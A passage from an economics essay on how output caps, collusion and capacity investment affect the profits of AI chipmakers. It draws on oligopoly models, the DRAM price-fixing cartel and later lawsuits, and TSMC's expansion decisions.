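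How the government divides the cap can matter as much as its size. If it gave the three firms equal thirds of the 50 chips, the low-cost firm's profit would fall from 1,225 to 1,000, and that firm would presumably oppose a cap it would have welcomed if shares were based on past production. Dividing by past production also keeps high-cost firms producing. Hepburn, Quah and Ritz (2012), in *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations*, point out that sellers in an oligopoly (a market with few sellers) typically miss their joint-profit maximum because they produce too much and don't leave production to the lowest-cost firms. A fixed division of the cap corrects only the overproduction.

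A firm does much worse when the cap applies to it alone. If only one of three identical sellers is capped, at 15 chips, the other two expand to 28.3 each, so the price rises only from 45 to 48.3. The capped firm's profit falls from 625 to 425, while each rival's rises to 803. In *Volume and Share Quotas in Oligopoly*, Okumura (2012) proves more generally that when Cournot sellers offer an identical product and one firm's binding quota shrinks, every firm without a binding quota produces more, but total output still falls.

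Okumura also shows that a firm bound by a quota earns more than it would under a tax that produced the same output. In the example, a tax of 13.3 per chip on one firm would also cut its output to 15, but would leave it with a profit of only 225. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock thought that producers' preference for quotas over taxes helped explain why governments so often choose direct limits. As Yohe summarises their argument, regulated producers have the means to press politicians for the quantity controls they favour.

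### Curved demand, rising costs and full factories

With two or more equal Cournot sellers, a cap that cuts output by a small enough amount raises total profit whatever the shape of demand, because each seller has ignored the loss its last chips caused the others. The shape of demand determines how far a cap can cut output before total profit falls below its uncapped level. If buyers cut their purchases less in response to the first price rises and more in response to later ones (as with P = 120 − Q²/100), three sellers make about 77 chips without a cap, and a cap raises their total profit only if it allows more than 46 per cent of that output. With straight-line demand, the threshold is 33 per cent.

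Constant elasticity, an extreme case, has the opposite effect. At the elasticity of 1.34 used for Nvidia, the most profitable cap for three equal sellers would cut their output to 23 per cent of its uncapped level and roughly double their profit.

Fewer caps are profitable when producers' costs rise with output. Godek (1991), in *Foreign Profits and the Political Economy of Quotas*, studied foreign producers who have such costs and compete fiercely. They already profit on the units that cost less to make, and a very low cap takes that profit away. In his main example, where imports have 40 per cent of the market, the exporters' profit is highest when a quota allows 69 per cent of free-trade imports, and it falls below the free-trade level only when the quota allows less than 38.5 per cent. With a constant cost per unit, any quota above zero would raise their profit.

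A shortage can remove the gain from a cap. If the number of buyers doubles while the three factories can still make only 75 chips, the output that maximises the firms' joint profit rises to 100 chips. Capacity already keeps output below that level, so any further limit reduces their profits. At 75 chips, the price is 82.5 and the margin is 76 per cent, up from 56 per cent before demand doubled.

Memory may well have been in this position in late 2026. If so, the table above overstates what the memory makers would gain from a cap now. It may be a better guide to the summer of 2025, before margins rose sharply, or to the years after the new plants open.

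### New producers

Higher prices attract newcomers. If the government holds the three firms to a combined 50 chips but an uncapped newcomer has the same costs, the newcomer makes 25. Total output returns to 75 and the price to 45, and the three original firms together earn 1,250, compared with 1,875 without a cap. The cap would leave them better off only if the newcomer's cost per chip were above 45, more than twice their own.

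If the United States, South Korea and Taiwan adopted a DRAM quota without China, China's CXMT could expand its output and erode the established firms' gains. Until CXMT had built new plants, though, those firms could still profit from the quota.

A cap that covers every seller, by contrast, can keep out newcomers. If the right to sell depends on past production, a new firm starts with no right to sell, so the quota protects established firms from the competition that their high prices would otherwise attract. They might value this protection even more than the higher prices.

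### Price wars

In 1883 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that sellers choose prices, not quantities. If the three firms make identical chips and each could supply the whole market, a price of 45 cannot last. Each firm earns 625 at that price, but one that charged 44 would win all 76 buyers and earn 1,824. The firms undercut one another until the price falls to their cost of 20 and nobody makes a profit. In this model, called Bertrand competition, two sellers are enough to produce that outcome.

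Producers then gain the most from a quota, because without one they earn no profit. Any cap between 0 and 100 chips gives them some profit, and a cap of 50 gives them 2,500. In general, the harder a few sellers compete on price, the more a quota can raise their profits.

Chipmakers choose prices, but they have to build factories first. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, analysed a market that works in this order. Two firms choose how much capacity to build, each learns what the other has built, and then they set prices. Under certain conditions, the firms end up with Cournot's quantities and price even though they compete on price.

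In the running example, suppose each of the three firms has built capacity for 25 chips, and the 20 per chip is the cost of that capacity. At a price of 45, they all sell out. A firm that cut its price to 44 would attract buyers it couldn't serve and earn less on the same 25 chips. A firm that raised its price to 46 would sell 24 chips, and its revenue would fall from 1,125 to 1,104. So no firm wants to change its price. When deciding how much to build, each firm can foresee that extra capacity will lower the price, so it faces the same decision as a Cournot seller choosing output.

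The proof assumes two identical firms, a demand curve that is straight or bends outwards, and capacity whose cost per unit does not fall as a firm builds more. It also assumes that buyers go to the cheapest seller first and that this seller serves those who value the product most, a rule that Kreps and Scheinkman admit is not harmless. *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield Cournot outcomes* extends the result to any number of identical firms, in a version where each firm names a price at which it will sell its entire capacity.

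Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, since the answer depends on the details of each market. They did not present their model as a description of any real industry. For chips, Cournot looks like the better starting point, because plants take years to build while prices can change every quarter. But companies sometimes build for demand that never arrives. A firm with a lot of idle capacity can serve the customers it wins by cutting its price, so the market moves towards Bertrand.

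### Export restraints and "facilitating practices"

The idea that a legal limit can enrich the companies it restricts is much older than AI policy. Sastry and colleagues grant that some limits on supply can suit producers, citing Ernest Gellhorn's 1975 article "An Introduction to Antitrust Economics".

Economists returned to the question in the 1980s, when Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States, a policy known as a voluntary export restraint. A 1986 agreement between the two countries also dealt with trade in memory chips. *Why Voluntary Export Restraints are 'Voluntary'* (Harris 1984, published 1985) argued that exporters might accept a limit willingly because it raises their profits. In its model, a home firm and a foreign firm sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. When the foreign firm can't expand, the home firm can raise its price first and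 the foreign firm can follow.

Krishna reached a similar result in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (1985; journal version 1989). A facilitating practice is an arrangement that helps rivals keep prices up without an explicit agreement. Normally, a home firm that raises its price loses customers to the foreign firm. If the foreign firm is already selling all that the restraint allows, it can't take those customers, so the home firm loses less by raising its price. The foreign firm can then charge more too.

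In Krishna's model, both firms' profits rise even when the limit equals what the foreign firm was already selling. Under Cournot competition, such a limit would change nothing. In her numerical example, the firms have no costs, and each firm's sales fall by 1.5 units when it raises its own price by 1 and rise by 1 unit when its rival raises its price by 1. With these numbers, a limit at the existing level of imports raises the home firm's expected profit by about 9 per cent and the foreign firm's by about 4 per cent. Both gains come from consumers. Krishna suggested that the restraint on Japanese cars may have benefited both Japanese and American carmakers.

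The argument holds only if the firms compete on price, buyers can substitute one firm's product for the other's, and the limit is not too severe. The home firm's gain shrinks as the products become less alike. *On Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are Voluntary* (Karikari, 1991) found that the exporter's gain depends crucially on how each firm responds to changes in its rival's behavior, and that those responses depend on demand, costs and how the firms compete.

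The model in Bjorksten (1994), *Voluntary Import Expansions and Voluntary Export Restraints in an Oligopoly Model*, is closer to the chip industry because its firms choose capacity before price, as in Kreps and Scheinkman. Bjorksten found that export restraints hurt the exporting country, contrary to Harris and Krishna. This agrees with the running example, where a cap on one Cournot seller hurt that seller and helped the others. A quota on only TSMC or only American designers would be this kind of cap, whereas a quota on the whole industry could raise every firm's profit.

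In all these models, the product itself is fixed. Krishna (1990) noted in a survey of the literature, *Export Restraints with Imperfect Competition*, that a restraint's effects on quality and investment often work in the opposite direction to its short-run effects on prices.

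## Agreement and parallel restraint among memory-chip makers

Rival sellers may be able to hold their output down without a legal cap. If they already do, they have much less to gain from a quota. In the running example, a cap of 40 chips would raise the profits of three competing firms, but if they had already settled on a combined 50 chips, it would lower each firm's profit from 833 to 800.

Within the chip industry, memory has the longest record on whether producers restrict supply together. DRAM makers ran a cartel around 2000, courts dismissed a second set of accusations in 2020 and 2022, and a third has been before a federal judge since June 2026.

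### Promises, threats and coincidences

The simplest way for rivals to reduce output is to agree to raise prices or cut production. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids such agreements, and managers who make them can go to prison.

Firms can also limit supply without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it expands production. Economists call this tacit collusion. Buyers pay as much as they would under a cartel, but American law generally allows tacit collusion because it involves no agreement.

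Several firms may also cut output at the same time because the same change has affected them all. Suppose demand in the example falls to P = 80 − Q. Three Cournot competitors would each cut production from 25 chips to 15 with no understanding between them, and the whole industry's output would fall by 40 per cent at once.

Parallel restraint is harder to attribute to coincidence when demand is rising. In Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to produce, if one firm cuts output for its own reasons, its rivals do best by expanding. If three firms all hold back during a boom, their restraint therefore needs another explanation, such as full factories, a more profitable product to make instead, or collusion.

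### When restraint lasts without a promise

A firm that meets its rivals only once does best by cheating, which earns it 1,111 instead of 833. But chipmakers face the same rivals every year. Suppose that each firm makes 17 chips as long as the others do, and that if any firm cheats, all three go back to making 25 chips permanently. A firm that cheats earns 1,111 that year and 625 in every later year. Compared with holding back, it gains 278 once and then loses 208 a year.

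Let δ be what a firm would accept today in place of 1 of profit next year. A loss of 208 in every future year is then worth 208 × (δ + δ² + …), or 208 × δ/(1 − δ), and holding back pays if

208 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 278, which means δ ≥ 278/(278 + 208) ≈ 0.57.

Restraint holds only if δ, the weight a firm gives next year's profit relative to this year's, is at least 0.57. Discounting alone seems unlikely to push a firm below that, since the firm would have to demand a return of more than about 75 per cent a year. But δ also depends on the chance that a lawsuit, a new competitor or something else will end the arrangement. A firm that values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, but sees a 40 per cent chance of a breakdown each year, has a δ of 0.54 and will cheat.

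The threshold moves a good deal with the details:

| Situation | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| Three firms hold output to 50 | 57% |
| The same, but rivals take two years to notice cheating | 76% |
| Ten firms hold output to 50 | 75% |
| Three firms, and demand doubles for this year only | 73% |
| Three firms hold output to 60 | 36% |

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive, which is why cartels work hard to share sales figures. A temporary boom also makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat's gain doubles while its later losses stay the same. In the last row, where the firms make a combined 60 chips, each still earns 800, only 33 less than the best possible, and a cheat gains just 100. Real firms that don't trust each other enough to hold combined output to 50 may well manage 60.

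A firm needs spare capacity to cheat or to punish a rival that does, so a firm whose factory can make only 17 chips can do neither. In a shortage, then, the model is of little use for understanding this quarter's output, and firms are instead tempted to build new plants.

We also can't tell from the model whether firms will hold back. Making 25 chips each every year is just as stable as making 17, and the arithmetic doesn't show how three firms would settle on 17 without talking.

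### The cartel of 1998 to 2002

According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010), ten DRAM producers coordinated the prices they charged large makers of computers and servers between July 1998 and June 2002, mostly through contacts between two firms at a time.

In the United States, four companies pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices: Infineon of Germany in 2004, Hynix (now SK hynix) and Samsung in 2005, and Elpida of Japan in 2006. By November 2006 prosecutors had also charged 17 individuals and secured fines of more than $731 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Elpida Memory Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty for Participating in DRAM Price-Fixing* (2006). Managers from all four companies accepted prison terms of four to eight months.

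| Company | US fine | European fine |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300m | €145.7m |
| Hynix | $185m | €51.5m |
| Infineon | $160m | €56.7m |
| Elpida | $84m | €8.5m, shared with NEC and Hitachi |
| Micron | none | none |

The remaining fines, on NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi and Nanya, brought the European total to €331 million. Micron took part but paid no European fine because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission in 2002. American prosecutors didn't charge the company either, though one of its sales managers admitted withholding and altering documents. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) wrongly lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty.

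According to the Department of Justice's *SAMSUNG AGREES TO PLEAD GUILTY AND TO PAY $300 MILLION CRIMINAL FINE* (2005), competitors in the scheme met, agreed what to charge particular customers (Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway), and quoted those prices. They then exchanged sales figures to check that everyone had kept to the agreed prices.

How well the cartel worked is less clear. *Collusion Along the Learning Curve* (Asmat 2016) provides the best evidence, covering three generations of DRAM sold at the time. The price of the oldest, the 16-megabit chip, rose by up to 25 per cent during the cartel's first phase, while the prices of the newer 64- and 128-megabit chips fell. In some of the guilty pleas, defendants conceded that prices dropped significantly at times and that the conspirators only slowed the decline.

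Asmat then compared the output of 11 cartel members with that of smaller makers outside the cartel. If members were restricting output, outsiders should have gained ground, most of all on the chips where collusion worked best. As expected, outsiders gained ground, and members cut their output of the 16-megabit chip by more than their output of newer chips. The size of the cut is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 24.6 per cent.

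Asmat's explanation is that DRAM makers learn by doing. As a firm makes more chips of one design, a smaller share of them come out defective, and the improvement is fastest when the design is new. A firm that cheats on a new chip therefore gets extra sales now and lower costs later. In the running example, if each extra chip made this year saved 5 in later costs, the gain from cheating would be 361 instead of 278, and δ would have to be at least 0.63. There are signs that at least one firm cheated on the newest chip. Firms that start producing a generation of chips early usually end up with the largest shares of that market, but this pattern was much weaker for the 128-megabit chip than for any other generation in the data.

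A price war interrupted the cartel from April to November 2001, when members cut prices to try to drive the struggling Hynix out of the market. Asmat calls this the "Kill Hynix" phase. State-owned banks rescued Hynix, and the members went back to fixing prices until American investigators issued a subpoena in June 2002.

This price war makes sense in the same terms as the repeated game, although it was not the punishment for cheating that the game describes. If two of the three firms in the example drove out the third, each could earn 1,250 a year instead of 833. Selling at cost for a year would lose each of them 833, which the extra 417 a year would recover in two years. A period of fierce competition is therefore weak evidence that an industry competes in the long run.

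An overcharge is the percentage by which a cartel raises the price above what buyers would otherwise have paid. The 25 per cent rise in the 16-megabit price is measured from the starting price, so it isn't the overcharge. DRAM prices usually fall over time, so the overcharge on that chip could have been more than 25 per cent. On the newer chips, it may have been close to zero.

*Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) reports a survey of 1,517 estimates of cartel overcharges, which found a median of 23.3 per cent overall and 30 per cent for international cartels. Compass Lexecon's *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* cites a later edition of that research, which puts the median at 25 per cent across 709 cartels. In the running example, a 25 per cent overcharge would raise the price from 45 to about 56 and cut output from 75 chips to 64, while full collusion would raise the price to 70.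 The DRAM cartel's members held meetings and shared sales figures, but if their overcharge was typical, they still fell well short of the maximum joint profit, and a mild legal cap could have raised their profits further.

Buyers eventually recovered some of the money. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Settlements Worth $310 Million to Benefit Purchasers of DRAM Memory Chips* (2014) announced settlements between American states and all the major DRAM makers.

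### The lawsuits over 2016 to 2018

By the time DRAM prices rose again in 2016, mergers and failures had left three large makers: Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. In 2018 people who had bought products containing DRAM sued all three, alleging that they had coordinated to limit supply and raise prices between 2016 and 2018.

The buyers had no direct evidence of an agreement, such as an email or a witness. The Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* requires a complaint to describe facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. The buyers therefore needed "plus factors", which are additional facts that point to an agreement. A typical plus factor is a decision that would have made sense for a firm only if it was sure its rivals would do the same.

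Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the case in September 2019. The buyers filed an amended complaint that October, according to Micron's law firm, Simpson Thacher (2022), and White rejected that one too. As Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Win Antitrust Appeal Over DRAM Prices* (2022) summarises it, White reasoned that a conspiracy explained the rising prices no better than similar firms in a concentrated market following similar strategies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in March 2022. Its three judges went through the alleged plus factors one by one, according to *Making History*, an account by Samsung's lawyers at O'Melveny. The full court declined to reconsider the case in May, according to Simpson's *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022).

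The appeals court gave little weight to evidence that executives had told investors about their restraint on supply and had met at trade conferences. Companies have ordinary reasons to do both, though outsiders often find such evidence suspicious.

Neither court found that the three makers had competed hard. Tacit collusion would have produced the same facts and the same rulings. The cases therefore do little to help a government predict how memory makers would react to a quota, since a cap costs firms the same whether they reached their low output through explicit agreement or the threat of retaliation.

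### From production cuts to record prices

SK hynix and Micron announced production cuts within three weeks of each other in late 2022. Samsung announced its own about four and a half months later, on 7 April 2023. The memory market was in a slump, so these cuts look much like each firm responding independently to falling demand. Samsung's delay fits that reading fairly well, though it would also fit a large firm waiting to see whether its rivals would carry out their cuts.

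Demand then recovered, but much of it was for HBM for AI accelerators. The makers moved factory space from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which needs more space per gigabyte. Between April and June 2025, all three announced that they would wind down most production of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM that many devices still used.

Ordinary DRAM prices have increased more than fivefold since 2025, according to TechSpot. The buyers in the current lawsuit allege a rise of 697 per cent, or nearly eightfold, over 18 months.

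### Garciaguirre v. Samsung

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five states sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron on 25 June 2026. They allege that the three makers, which together had more than 91 per cent of world DRAM revenue in late 2025, used the move to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to restrict the supply of ordinary memory. They argue that in a competitive market at least one maker would have expanded production to take advantage of the high prices, forcing the others to follow.

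LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations and the ruling on them. According to the buyers, all three makers signed long-term contracts that committed capacity to HBM, while Samsung and SK hynix refused to sign similar contracts with major customers for ordinary DRAM. Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer memory brand. In January 2026 all three began asking customers almost the same questions about how they planned to use the DRAM they were ordering.

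In September, the makers asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling it a "repackaged version" of the one the Ninth Circuit had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims* (2026) summarises their argument that the new material about the AI boom didn't fix the problems with the old case. In their view, booming demand for AI was the obvious and innocent explanation for their conduct.

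Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case on 14 November 2026, but she accepted several of the makers' points.

| Allegation | Judge Wise's view |
|---|---|
| Production cuts in 2022 and 2023 | Parallel, in spite of Samsung's delay |
| Shift of capacity to HBM | Parallel, but insufficient alone, because HBM was more profitable when the shift began |
| Long contracts for HBM only, closure of Crucial, no expansion at record prices | Suggests an agreement |
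| Delayed or halted plants | Suggests an agreement |
| Decisions to leave DDR4 within one quarter | Suggests an agreement |
| Near-identical questions to customers | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| Withdrawal from DDR3, an even older type | Not parallel, because Micron kept making it |
| Public statements to investors | No stronger than in the earlier suit |
| Meetings at industry conferences | Not relied on |
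| Concentrated market | Neutral |

The questionnaires seem to be the most important difference between this case and the earlier one. The AI boom and the move to HBM began years before January 2026, so Wise didn't think they explained why three companies would start vetting customers in the same month. The makers objected that nobody had alleged they shared the questions with each other. Wise replied that the buyers didn't need such direct evidence at this stage.

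She treated market structure as neutral, and the repeated game suggests a reason. Having only three sellers makes it easier both to keep a secret agreement and to restrict supply without one.

### What the order decides

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must take the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and decide whether they make an agreement plausible. Wise heard no witnesses and weighed no evidence from the defendants. Her order lets the case continue, but it doesn't mean the companies are guilty, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Micron, Samsung* points out.

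The makers said in their defence that they left DDR4 partly because they feared Chinese competition. Wise set this explanation aside because it wasn't in the complaint, so the order leaves open whether it is true.

The makers' formal answers are due on 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is set for January 2027. If the case continues, the buyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Before a trial, they would normally have to produce evidence that tends to rule out the makers having acted independently, a much harder test than showing that their claim is plausible. The court would also have to decide whether the buyers who sued can represent all buyers as a class.

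### AI demand or an agreement?

A profitable new product can make ordinary memory scarce without any collusion. Suppose the factory space that makes one ordinary chip could instead earn a profit of 60 from HBM, and that the three firms can sell as much HBM as they like at that profit. An ordinary chip now costs a firm 80: 20 to make and 60 in lost HBM profit. Three Cournot competitors would cut their combined output of ordinary chips from 75 to 30, and the price would double from 45 to 90.

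If the three colluded over ordinary chips as well, they would make only 20 and charge 100. Most of the shortage in this example comes from HBM, and collusion would make it moderately worse. So a severalfold price increase is, by itself, poor evidence of collusion.

Profits per unit of factory space would be better evidence. In the example, competing firms earn 70 from the space an ordinary chip takes up, not far above the 60 they could get from HBM, while colluding firms earn 80. The wider the gap between ordinary chips and HBM, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to explain why no firm moves capacity back. Tom's Hardware has reported that Micron's margin on consumer memory reached 88 per cent in 2026, above its company-wide margin. This suggests that HBM was no longer clearly the better use of a factory, which counts somewhat against the makers. But margins as a share of price don't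 measure what each product earns per wafer, and long HBM contracts may have prevented Micron from returning quickly to ordinary memory.

A maker acting alone could have good reason to sign the contracts that the buyers treat as suspicious. Memory makers had just been through a slump, and a customer that commits to buying for several years removes much of the risk from another. A maker that expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise would also have had good reason to refuse long contracts for it. Refusals after prices had reached record levels are harder to understand, because locking in those prices would have been attractive.

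The questionnaires are harder for the makers to explain. In a shortage, customers often order more than they need, and any seller would want to find out who is hoarding. That can explain why three makers asked questions, and perhaps why they all began within a few weeks, but not why the wording was nearly identical. The wording could have an innocent explanation, such as a large customer passing one maker's form to another, or a trade template that all three used. Drafts and emails would probably show whether the makers coordinated, as they did for the earlier cartel, where investigators found messages about a shared spreadsheet of price targets.

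Internal documents could also distinguish tacit collusion from competition. A board that rejected a new production line because it expected too little demand would be making an ordinary business decision. If it did so for fear that rivals would retaliate by expanding too, that would be lawful without an agreement, but it would suggest that the makers were already near their preferred output and would lose from a further cut.

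The firms' investment plans can be used to test for collusion without access to private emails. Suppose demand in the example doubles permanently and each of the three firms has capacity for 25 chips. Competing firms would each want to double their capacity, for a total of 150 chips. Colluding firms would want a total of only 100, an increase of a third. Because plants take years to build, the amount of capacity firms plan to add is better evidence than their current production.

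The plans known so far are mixed evidence on whether memory-chip makers are restraining supply together. SK hynix has promised to invest more in 2027, as one would expect of a competing firm. But most of the industry's major new plants probably won't start production until 2028, and if Samsung and Micron delayed plants, as the buyers allege, those delays are part of the reason. Delays dating from the slump of 2022 and 2023 would be unremarkable, but they would be much more suspicious if they continued after prices rose sharply.

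There is also some evidence that the makers compete hard in HBM. Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake its rivals there in 2027, and a cartel would normally try to keep shares stable. But firms can compete over one product and collude over another. Asmat's theory predicts competition over HBM, which is new, because firms still learn quickly by making more of it, and collusion over DDR4, which is old, because they have little left to learn. However, firms that don't collude also retire their oldest products first, so cuts to DDR4 would not by themselves show collusion.

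Asmat compared the earlier cartel's members with producers outside it, and the same comparison can be made for the alleged agreement. If the three large makers are holding back ordinary DRAM, other producers should be taking market share from them, and to some extent this has happened. The three had a combined 87 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, down from the more than 91 per cent that the buyers report for a year earlier. Nanya's rapid growth fits the same pattern.

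Outsiders would gain market share even if the large makers had moved to HBM for innocent reasons, so those gains don't show whether the move was innocent. The speed of expansion at China's CXMT is better evidence. If CXMT added a lot of new capacity within a year or two of the price rise, the other makers could less plausibly blame construction time for their own slow growth. If CXMT also struggled to grow, their explanation would be more plausible, though American restrictions on chipmaking equipment could also have held CXMT back. Comparing each producer's quarterly shipments of ordinary DRAM and orders for new capacity since early 2025 would be a better test than comparing revenue shares, because prices changed so much and the large makers' revenue includes HBM.

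## Restraint through investment: how many factories to build

Chip producers settle most of their output years before they sell it, when they decide how many factories to build. A plant for the most advanced chips costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, according to the International Center for Law and Economics white paper *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build. The $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC then planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. Most of the new supply would arrive in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC could only get more out of its existing plants, for instance by converting 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre ones.

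Running a chip plant costs much less than building one. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion and lasts five years. The owner bears $4 billion a year whether or not the plant makes any chips, and shutting it saves only materials, electricity and some wages. Producers therefore rarely leave an advanced plant idle while buyers want its chips, though they do cut production in slumps, as the memory makers did in 2022 and 2023. A producer that wanted to restrict supply would save far more by not building the plant than by idling it.

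### A shortage without market power

Firms have to build before they know what demand will be, so they can run short of capacity even when they compete hard. Suppose the price of a chip, minus the cost of running the plant, will be 150 − Q in a boom and 50 − Q in a slump, and the two are equally likely. Capacity costs 20 per chip, which firms have to pay in advance.

Competing firms keep building as long as another unit of capacity earns more than 20 on average. If they can make more than 50 chips, they undercut one another in a slump until the price just covers running costs. Capacity then earns nothing in a slump, so it has to earn 40 in a boom to average 20. The boom price is 40 above running cost when firms sell 110 chips, so they build capacity for 110.

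A single firm also needs its last unit of capacity to bring in 40 in a boom. Its marginal revenue in a boom is 150 − 2Q, which equals 40 at 55 chips. In a slump it makes only 25 chips, because selling more would reduce its revenue.

| | Competing firms | Single firm |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 110 | 55 |
| Price above running cost in a boom | 40 | 95 |
| Chips made in a slump | 50 | 25 |
| Price above running cost in a slump | 0 | 25 |
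| Share of capacity used in a slump | 45% | 45% |
| Average profit | 0 | 1,825 |

In a boom, both industries run every line and charge much more than running cost. The competing firms together earn 2,200 after paying for their capacity, and they lose the same amount in a slump. Someone who looked only at boom years might well accuse them of restricting supply.

A very high price in a boom doesn't prove market power either. If firms thought a boom had only a one-in-five chance, each unit of capacity would have to earn 100 in a boom to be worth building. Competing firms would then build only 50 units, and in a boom they would charge more than the 95 that a single firm charges when booms and slumps are equally likely.

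With either set of odds, the single firm builds half as much as competing firms would, so its capacity grows by the same percentage as theirs when the outlook improves. Three Cournot competitors would build 82.5, also a fixed fraction of the competitive level. Producers' average profit over good and bad years is therefore a better sign of underbuilding than shortages, idle lines or the pace of expansion.

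### Reasons to build more

Buyers lose a great deal when a single firm stops at 55 units of capacity. A 56th unit would produce a chip worth 94 above running cost in a boom, or 47 on average, which is more than twice what the capacity costs. The firm doesn't build it because the extra chip would lower the price of the other 55. Buyers would gain by paying someone else to build it.

Some large chip buyers are now supporting alternatives to TSMC. Nvidia has invested in Intel, which is trying to establish a foundry business, and Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC is negotiating over a role in Terafab and insists on running any shared plant.

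However, a new foundry takes a long time to become a serious alternative. Wei told investors that a customer needs two or three years to learn to make full use of an advanced process, then another one or two to reach high volume. Each buyer also has some reason to let the others pay for the new foundry, because lower chip prices would benefit them all.

Buyers can instead pay the dominant firm to expand. TSMC had received about $3.8 billion in advance payments for future capacity by late 2021, according to ICLE. Such payments protect a foundry against a slump, but making more chips would still lower its prices.

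A dominant firm may also build more to keep rivals out, a strategy the economist Michael Spence analysed in 1977. With P = 120 − Q as before, suppose the 20 per chip is the cost of capacity and running the plant costs nothing. A firm with no rivals would earn the most by building 50. Suppose also that a rival would have to spend 400 on research before it could make any chips. If the firm builds 50 and runs them all, the rival can make 25, sell them at 45 and earn 625, which more than covers its research. If the firm builds 60 and runs them all, the rival can earn at most 400 before paying for research, so it gains nothing by entering. Building 60 lowers the firm's profit from 2,500 to 2,400, but building 50 and letting the rival in would lower it to 1,250.

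Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that a rival might not take this threat seriously, because capacity deters entry only if the firm would use it after the rival enters. Suppose the rival enters anyway and makes 20 chips. The firm would then earn 2,400 in revenue if it ran all 60 units of capacity, but 2,500 if it ran only 50. It would therefore leave 10 units idle, and a rival that foresaw this would enter.

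Deterrence is more credible in a growing market. Suppose the number of buyers doubles while the firm still has capacity for 50 chips. A rival could make 75 and earn 2,813 before paying for its research. If the firm had already expanded to 100, which is now its preferred output, the rival could expect only about 1,422. A rival with research costs of 2,000 would therefore enter unless the firm had already expanded. The firm would earn 1,875 if it expanded too late and 5,000 if it expanded in time. The threat of entry thus gives a dominant firm a strong reason to expand promptly, though not necessarily beyond the output it would choose anyway.

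Learning by doing, which gave members of the DRAM cartel a reason to cheat on new chips, also favours building early. TSMC's new processes are less profitable at first. In January 2026 TSMC expected its 3-nanometre margin to reach the company average only later that year. In July it expected the rapid start of 2-nanometre production to reduce its overall gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. These lower margins partly reflect the cost of new equipment, but a firm that starts early also gains experience sooner. In the running example, if each chip made now saved 5 in later costs, a single firm would treat its cost as 15 rather than 20 and make only slightly more chips, 52.5 instead of 50.

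### Was TSMC too cautious?

In *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 essay in his newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson called TSMC a brake on the AI industry. TSMC's capital spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023 and slightly less in 2024, while the big cloud companies greatly increased their own investment following the release of ChatGPT. Thompson argued that, because plants take so long to build, TSMC's hesitation in those years caused the chip shortage that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were now describing to investors.

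Thompson nevertheless thought TSMC's caution was rational. Almost all of a foundry's costs come from its plants and equipment, and those costs don't fall when demand does. If TSMC built too much, its large margins could turn into large losses, and spare capacity could keep its prices low for years. If it built too little, cloud companies would bear much of the cost, because they would miss out on revenue from the extra chips. Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and said a careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC.

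Any foundry would worry about paying for an empty plant, but mainly a large one would worry about low prices. Thompson's remedy also assumes that TSMC has market power. He wanted chip buyers to help Samsung or Intel become real competitors, because TSMC would invest more if it risked losing customers, and its rivals' plants would add to total capacity. In the uncertain market above, a second firm would raise capacity from 55 to 73. But Thompson didn't claim that TSMC had underbuilt to raise its prices, and its spending record doesn't show that it did.

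Thompson revised the January essay in April, according to notes on *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026). In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion and announced another $100 billion for Arizona. Wei attributed the larger budget mainly to rising demand and secondarily to more expensive equipment.

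By October TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction. It planned 13 in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it was now building extra 3-nanometre plants, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). Wei also said that TSMC did not want to leave business to others.

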